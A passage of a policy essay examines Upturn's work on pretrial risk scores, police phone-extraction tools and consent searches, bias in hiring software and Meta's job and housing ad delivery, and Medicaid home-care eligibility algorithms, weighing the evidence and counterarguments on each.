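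Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people with a certain record used to miss court, so a tool assigns them a 20% risk. The court then starts sending text message reminders, and the number falls to 150. The true risk is now 15%, but the tool still assigns 20%. If judges usually detain people who score above 18%, they will usually detain people in this group, even though their true risk is now below that cutoff. New data can correct the score, but the court has to release enough people under the new system to collect it. The tool may still rank people correctly even when its percentages are too high.

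Defenders of the scores compare them with judges' unaided decisions. Law360's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* pointed out that US jails hold at least half a million people awaiting trial, many because they can't afford bail that a judge set quickly and without meaningful input from the defense. Using past New York City cases, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that using an algorithm could reduce the number of people jailed by up to 42% without increasing the rate of missed court dates.

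That was a simulation, and real judges don't have to follow a score. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson 2018) found that releases rose only slightly when Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, and that the change faded as judges went back to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that judges appeared to ignore the tools' recommendations. The defenders may be right that a good score could do better than a hurried judge, but they haven't shown that giving judges scores keeps many people out of jail. Reminders and an end to unaffordable bail don't require judges to trust a score.

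### What the phone records showed

Upturn took a stricter position on mobile device forensic tools, which can often copy a phone's contents even when the phone is locked. *Mass Extraction* (Koepke, Weil and colleagues, 2020) investigated how many agencies had the tools and how they used them. Yu was one of its five authors.

Starting in February 2019, Upturn sent more than 110 public records requests to police departments, sheriffs, prosecutors and crime labs. It asked for purchase records, usage logs and policies, and checked the answers against spending and grant databases. It received more than 12,000 pages. Some agencies refused, and the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, quoted a fee of more than $700,000. Upturn sued the New York police for their records.

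The researchers found that at least 2,000 of the country's roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies had bought the tools. The 50 largest police departments had all bought them or had easy access to them. Only 44 agencies disclosed how often they used the tools, and they logged at least 50,000 extractions (copies of phones' data) between 2015 and 2019.

Koepke and colleagues concluded that the national total was in the hundreds of thousands. This is an estimate, because the 44 agencies were not a random sample, but the remaining agencies with the tools would have had to search an average of only about 15 phones a year each to bring the total to 200,000.

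Of the 81 agencies that answered the question about policies, 40 had none. Only nine of the other 41 had policies that Koepke and colleagues considered detailed enough to guide an officer.

Police used the tools to investigate murder and child abuse, but also shoplifting, graffiti and public intoxication. In one case, officers wanted to search four phones after a fight over $70 at a McDonald's. In the Dallas logs, murder was the most common offense, followed by drug offenses.

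None of the logs recorded race or ethnicity. Koepke and colleagues inferred that the searches fall disproportionately on Black and Latino people because drug arrests do. This is likely, but nobody can use the logs to confirm it, measure the disparity, or tell whether police search Black suspects' phones more often than those of white suspects arrested for the same offense. Oddly, the details that Koepke and colleagues want police to publish about future searches don't include race either.

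### Consent searches and *Riley v. California*

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. But police don't need a warrant if the owner consents, and some agencies rely heavily on consent.

| Agency | Phones in the records | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harris County Sheriff, Texas | 1,583 | 47% by warrant; the rest by consent or because the phone was "abandoned/deceased" |
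| Anoka County Sheriff, Minnesota | 497 | 38% by consent |
| Denver police | 437 | Nearly half by warrant |
| Atlanta police | At least 985 | About 10% by consent form |

The 53% figure from Harris County combines searches made with consent and searches of phones whose owners had died or left them behind, so it is not the share for consent alone.

In a 2021 interview with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Yu called consent in policing "essentially a legal fiction". People who know that officers can detain them may not feel free to refuse, and they may expect an officer to glance at a few messages when police will actually copy everything.

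The best evidence for Yu's view is a laboratory study that Koepke and colleagues cite. Experimenters asked participants to unlock their phones and hand them over for an unsupervised search, and more than 97% did. Only 14.1% of a separate group thought a reasonable person would agree. People may trust an experimenter more than a police officer, but they also have less to fear from refusing.

Telling people that they can refuse a search may not make them less likely to consent. In comments to Seattle's city council, Upturn cited a study in which people who were told they could refuse were just as likely to agree as those who were not. Data on traffic stops in Ohio showed no fall in consent after the state began requiring such warnings.

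Yu described a Wisconsin case, *State v. Burch*, to show what can happen after someone consents to a phone search. Police investigating a hit-and-run asked George Burch if they could see his text messages. He agreed and signed a vague form, and they copied the whole phone. They found nothing about the hit-and-run but kept the copy. Months later, a different agency searched it in a murder investigation and found location data suggesting Burch had been nearby and evidence that he had viewed news about the killing. A jury convicted him of the murder.

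### Interim rules or withdrawal

*Burch* also supports the police's position, because detectives would have lost evidence about a murder if the first department had deleted the data. Police and prosecutors say they need phone data particularly for homicide and child abuse investigations, and Koepke and colleagues accept that in some places police mostly use the tools in cases involving serious harm. They still wrote that nobody in law enforcement should use the tools, calling them "simply too powerful" for police to have.

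They offered five recommendations for the meantime. One was to end the "plain view" exception for digital searches. The exception lets officers lawfully searching a house for stolen credit cards, for example, seize cocaine they see on the kitchen counter. But a keyword search of a copied phone can bring almost anything into view.

| Recommendation | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
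| Ban consent searches of phones | Make police find another legal basis, usually a warrant | Police can get warrants easily |
| End the plain view exception | Keep a search from spreading to unrelated crimes | Police could lose evidence of a serious crime |
| Require audit logs and screen recordings | Let judges and defense lawyers see what officers looked at | Someone has to check them |
| Delete unrelated data within 30 days | Prevent later searches of the copy | Police may decide what counts as unrelated |
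| Publish records of use every month | Show how often police use the tools, and for what | Agencies may underreport, as they seem to with wiretaps |

Koepke and colleagues admitted most of these weaknesses. They wrote that audit logs "will not improve police behavior", though the logs might help a defendant get evidence excluded. Banning consent searches would probably have the largest immediate effect in places like Anoka County. But a warrant may not narrow the search much. Upturn told Seattle that many of the warrants it had studied allowed a search of "any and all data", and Yu likened warrants to a "speed bump".

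When EFF's interviewers suggested a compromise, allowing the tools only for serious crimes, Yu said he would "worry about even legitimizing the use of these tools in certain cases". He argued that a charge is only an accusation and that people should have the same rights whatever the charge. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had made much the same complaint about legitimacy against Upturn five years earlier.

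Yu's argument would also count against federal wiretap law, which restricts wiretaps to listed offenses and so protects people suspected of minor crimes without treating anyone as guilty. A similar list for phones would rule out the shoplifting and graffiti searches that Koepke and colleagues found hard to justify. Yu has more reason to doubt that police would keep to such a limit. The police chief in Rochester, New York, told the city council that a phone-unlocking tool could "never be used" for a marijuana violation, but Upturn had found warrants for marijuana cases elsewhere. The council approved the purchase unanimously, although every member of the public who sent comments opposed it.

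When the interviewers asked what the world would look like without the tools, Yu answered that "public safety is not the same as policing". He meant that housing, jobs and education make people safe, and that a criminal record makes it harder to get work. This is a reasonable case for spending less on police, but it leaves open how detectives should investigate murders in the meantime and how many unsolved cases would be acceptable. The logs don't resolve this either, because they don't show how often a phone search solved a case.

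Susan Landau, a computer security scholar, took a middle position. In *Law Enforcement Is Accessing Locked Devices Quite Well, Thank You*, Landau (2020) supported Upturn's five recommendations as a way to control the tools. She also thought *Mass Extraction* had ended the debate over whether encryption was locking police out of phones. But that argument depends on police having the tools. If legislatures took them away, police would have a stronger case for making Apple and Google weaken their encryption, which would put every phone owner at risk.

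For now, rules that require warrants and allow exceptions seem easier to defend than complete withdrawal, at least for murder and child abuse. The case for withdrawal is much stronger for minor offenses, because the search exposes just as much of a person's life and the likely benefit is small.

Courts and legislatures have adopted some of what Upturn recommends. When *Mass Extraction* appeared, New Mexico, Utah and California already had laws requiring police to delete or seal some of the data. In *People v. Hughes* (2020), Michigan's Supreme Court held that a warrant to search a phone for evidence of drug dealing did not let police search it for evidence of a robbery. But in 2021 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let Burch's conviction stand, reasoning that even if the second search was unlawful, excluding the evidence would not deter police misconduct.

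No state appears to have taken the tools away from its police. Courts in New Jersey and Minnesota restricted consent searches at traffic stops in the early 2000s, and in 2021 a police reform commission urged Washington, D.C., to ban all consent searches. The D.C. Council's 2022 policing law still allows these searches but requires officers to explain that people can refuse.

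## Who must show that hiring, advertising and benefits systems are fair

Job applicants may not know when software has rejected them, yet enforcement of US discrimination law depends mostly on their complaints. *Urging the Biden Administration to Address Technology's Role in Hiring Discrimination*, by Yu, Rieke and Duarte, pointed out that by January 2021 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, had not acted on any complaint about new hiring technology.

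A disparate impact case has three steps. The applicant shows that a hiring practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer then argues that the practice is a business necessity, for instance because it predicts how well people will do the job. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, another method that would serve the employer's purpose and do less harm to the group. An applicant who can't examine the employer's hiring software will struggle with the first step and is very unlikely to complete the third.

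Upturn argues that companies that build or use such software should look for discrimination themselves and remove it. The main reason, which Rieke and Bogen (2018) gave in *Help Wanted*, is that bias will arise in predictive hiring tools "by default" unless someone takes active measures against it. If they are right, a company that has never checked its hiring tools for bias probably has biased tools.

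### Bias at four stages of hiring

Rieke and Bogen divided hiring into four stages and examined the products vendors sold for each. The software rarely decided who got a job, but it often rejected people automatically, mostly at the early stages.

| Stage | A tool on sale in 2018 | How bias can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing (finding possible applicants) | ZipRecruiter nudged people to apply if they resembled applicants the employer had given a "thumbs up" | The employer's existing tastes affect who hears about the job |
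| Screening | Ideal graded resumes from A to D, using the employer's past decisions | The software copies past prejudice |
| Interviewing | HireVue scored recorded answers using facial expressions, voice and word choice | The software may misread accents, disabilities or darker-skinned women's faces |
| Selection (the final choice and the offer) | Oracle predicted whether a candidate would accept a particular salary | Existing pay gaps can carry over into new offers |

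Vendors often pointed out that their software ignored race and sex, but other details can stand in for them. Commuting distance, for example, can stand in for race. One resume-screening company found that its model treated being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as strong signs of success.

Suppose a company employs 100 men and 100 women who do equally good work, but managers rate 50 of the men and only 30 of the women as top performers. Sixty of the men and ten of the women played lacrosse, which has no effect on their ratings. Of the 70 lacrosse players, 33 are rated top performers (47%), compared with 47 of the other 130 employees (36%). Software trained on these ratings will score lacrosse players higher even if its data omits sex, and 86% of the lacrosse players are men.

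For the same reason, a correlation with past success may not justify a test. Federal guidelines from 1978 let employers defend a test by showing that it correlates significantly with important elements of job performance. In a large enough company, playing lacrosse would pass as a test, but only because managers had underrated women. Rieke and Bogen wanted regulators and psychologists to reconsider how much a correlation should count. They cited a McKinsey finding that only 14% of executives believed they could tell their company's high performers from its low performers.

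### The vendors' case

Vendors argue that recruiters are biased too, and that software can treat applicants more consistently. Rieke and Bogen partly agreed, and praised LinkedIn for adjusting its search results so that each page had the same proportion of women as the whole pool of suitable candidates. Pymetrics, which scores applicants on computer games, tested its models for racial and gender gaps and published its testing tool's code, though outsiders couldn't audit the models it built for employers. But in *All the Ways Hiring Algorithms Can Introduce Bias*, Bogen thought predictive hiring technology was far more likely to reduce fairness than to promote it.

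Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, provide evidence for both sides. They used applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company to work out whom two software models would have chosen for a first interview. The standard model picked the applicants who seemed most likely to get and accept an offer. The other model also gave higher scores to applicants whose chances were more uncertain, so that the company would learn about kinds of applicants it had seldom interviewed.

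Suppose one applicant has an estimated 30% chance of being hired, give or take 5 points, and another has an estimated 25% chance, give or take 15 points. The standard model ranks the first applicant higher, while the exploring model ranks the second higher because that applicant's chance could be as high as 40%.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
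|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

The vendors were right that software could beat recruiters, at least at finding people this company would hire. But the standard model, which works the way most hiring software does, cut the share of chosen applicants who were Black or Hispanic by more than half. The exploring model raised that share and kept most of the improvement in hiring. Even when Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and sex from it, it chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

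The company never interviewed many of the applicants the two models picked, so Li and colleagues estimated the models' hiring rates from similar applicants whom it did interview. Their measure of success also depends on the company's own hiring decisions, which may be biased, and they had performance ratings for only a few of the people hired. The study covers only one company, so it can't settle the general question. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* and concluded that whether such software can be less biased than low-tech methods "remains unanswered".

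The exploring model looks like a less discriminatory alternative to the standard one, although a court would have to decide whether its 27% hiring rate serves the employer well enough when the standard model reaches 32%. A rejected applicant could not have found this alternative, because Li and colleagues needed the company's records to build and test it. This strongly supports Upturn's position, since usually only the employer and its vendor can make the comparison.

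### Who saw the job ads

People who never see a job ad have even less to base a complaint on. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested whether Facebook's ad delivery could exclude people an advertiser meant to reach. Bogen and Rieke were co-authors, but Yu was not.

The researchers bought ads for 11 kinds of jobs, with five different pictures for each. They ran all the ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so only the content and the linked job listings differed. Facebook told them how many men and women each ad reached but didn't report race.

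The researchers estimated viewers' race using North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded records for about 900,000 white voters from the media markets around Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham, and for about 892,000 Black voters from other markets, including Charlotte and Greensboro. Facebook reported which market each viewer was in, so the researchers counted a viewer in Raleigh as white and one in Charlotte as Black. They couldn't classify the roughly 10% of viewers who were outside these markets.

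Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white, while ads for janitor jobs reached one over 65% female and over 75% Black.

In another experiment, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but a computer could still read the image. When they targeted the whole country, Facebook showed the stereotypically male pictures to audiences that were about 60% men, and the stereotypically female ones to audiences that were about 45% men. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and predicting whom they would interest.

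The figures for race are less certain than those for sex. The white and Black voters in the job experiment lived in separate areas, so greater interest in janitor jobs around Charlotte would look like a racial difference. The researchers avoided this problem by running each housing ad twice and switching which race came from which markets. The audiences still ranged from about 51% to over 72% Black. These results cover only the researchers' own ads, so they can't be used to estimate the gaps on Facebook as a whole.

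### What Meta changed

In 2019, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code, but the agreement didn't change how Facebook's own system chose which of the targeted users saw an ad. In June 2022, its parent company, Meta, settled a federal lawsuit over housing ads. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta stopped using its Special Ad Audience tool for these ads and built what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

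The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. If men make up half of the eligible audience but receive 40% of the views, the variance is 10%. The system then changes Meta's bids in its ad auctions so that more men see the ad. Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement required Meta to keep variance to 10% or less for race in 81% of ads and for gender in 91.7%.

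In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's system from outside the company by running 36 pairs of identical ads. They labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turned the system on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it.

The system had much less effect on job and credit ads, to which Meta had extended it voluntarily. The audience for a hair product ad was 60–65% Black with no label, 43–44% with the housing label and 55–60% with a job or credit label. The disparity with a job or credit label was above the 10% limit that applies to housing ads.

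The settlement's measure is also based on views instead of people. Imana and colleagues noted that an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no gender variance. On average, turning on Meta's system reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.02%. They found that dividing the budget between groups reached more people in every group, at lower cost, than Meta's system, so the extra cost seems to come largely from Meta's design.

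Court oversight ran through June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. Meta still limits how advertisers can target these ads, and its *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026) describes special targeting settings for them that took effect a month after oversight was due to end. But Meta does not appear to have said publicly whether it still corrects how the ads are delivered, which is where Ali and colleagues found the problem.

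### Home care by formula

Upturn takes a stricter position on public benefits than on hiring. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for help at home with tasks such as dressing and taking medicine. To qualify for this help, people must need a level of care they would otherwise get only in an institution. In *Calculated Need*, Osman, Paul and Weil studied the algorithms that four states and Washington, D.C., use to decide who meets this requirement, based on answers to a standardized assessment.

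Missouri began using a new scoring algorithm on October 1, 2024. A state spokesperson said that nearly 8,000 older and disabled people could lose their home care over the following year, KBIA (2024) reported. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which Upturn runs with two other organisations, wrote a guide to the algorithm and thanked the state for making the algorithm public. Disclosure was useful here because advocates can use the formula to check a client's score.

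Osman and colleagues argued that the algorithms can't be objective measures of need, because a person who qualifies in one state might not qualify in many others. They thought debates about accuracy hid a political choice about who deserves care. They concluded in Upturn's *Calculated Need* that there are no "good" automated tools for these decisions.

They are right that the cutoff is a political choice. But states could set different cutoffs without any software, and caseworkers using their own judgment might treat similar people differently. When the formula is published, people can at least see which answers counted against them. The objection is more convincing when a state hides its formula or sets the cutoff to fit its budget.

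States also have a practical reason to automate. Missouri must now check many Medicaid recipients' eligibility twice a year instead of once, and its social services department has asked for more than 200 extra workers, according to The Beacon (2026). The department says that no AI tool there makes adverse eligibility decisions. That limit is sensible because, as Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) noted, even a small mismatch between a person's applications can end benefits they are entitled to.

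### What Yu asked the government to do

Yu set out his own view of who should do the checking in the hiring memo to the Biden administration, which he wrote with Rieke and Natasha Duarte. Seven other organisations joined it. Yu had argued that phone owners' right to refuse a search gave them little real protection, and the memo was similarly doubtful about relying on individual complaints. It proposed that:

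- the EEOC open investigations without waiting for complaints
- the office that audits federal contractors ask which selection methods they use and how they check the effects
- agencies update the 1978 guidelines, which employers might read as accepting a correlation alone
- the EEOC encourage vendors and employers to design, test and audit their tools to prevent discriminatory effects
- record-keeping rules cover everyone whom software screens, including people who never formally applied

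Testing achieves little unless a company that finds a problem looks for a better method, though the memo doesn't mention such "less discriminatory alternatives" by name. Upturn later supported a draft White House memorandum that would require federal agencies to test many of their own systems for discrimination, monitor those systems, and reduce any discrimination they found.

Yu and his co-authors also urged agencies to consult "impacted communities". The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had accused Upturn of failing to do this in its work on predictive policing. In Upturn's 2026 announcement of Park's appointment, Yu praised her values as "rooted in the communities most affected by the material harms of technology".

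### The federal retreat and the states

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1965 order behind many of the contractor audits that Yu had wanted to strengthen. In April he told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. *Digital Ethnonationalism* (Citron and Overton, 2026) describes federal reversals of safeguards against biased AI in lending, housing, employment and government purchasing. Federal employment law still covers disparate impact, so rejected applicants can sue, but they now have less help from the government.

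States differ on whether a discriminatory effect is enough to break the law. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. A Texas law that took effect the same month prohibits intentional discrimination and says that a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. A product could therefore be legal under the Texas act but illegal for employers to use in Illinois.

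Technology companies and their allies argue that differences between state laws slow innovation and that the country needs a single standard. In December 2025, Trump signed an order intended to block state AI laws. The Leadership Conference (2025) pointed out that the Senate had rejected a similar block by 99 votes to 1 months earlier. Complying with many different laws is a burden, especially for small companies, but blocking state laws before Congress has passed a replacement would leave some people with less protection. In July 2026, The Leadership Conference (2026) asked a commission of House Democrats to support mandatory bias testing and to write disparate impact liability into AI legislation.

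Another objection is that reducing racial gaps requires companies to take race into account. A company can't measure a gap without knowing or estimating people's race, and choosing a model because of its racial results may look like disparate treatment. Meta's system doesn't use a viewer's race directly when it bids, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that, if the system works, the effect is the same as if it did.

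This objection is stronger against quotas than against a search for better models. *Ricci*, the firefighters' case, still allowed employers to design a fair test in advance. An employer could use the version of Li and colleagues' exploring model that does not use race as an input, and collect data on race only to check the results.
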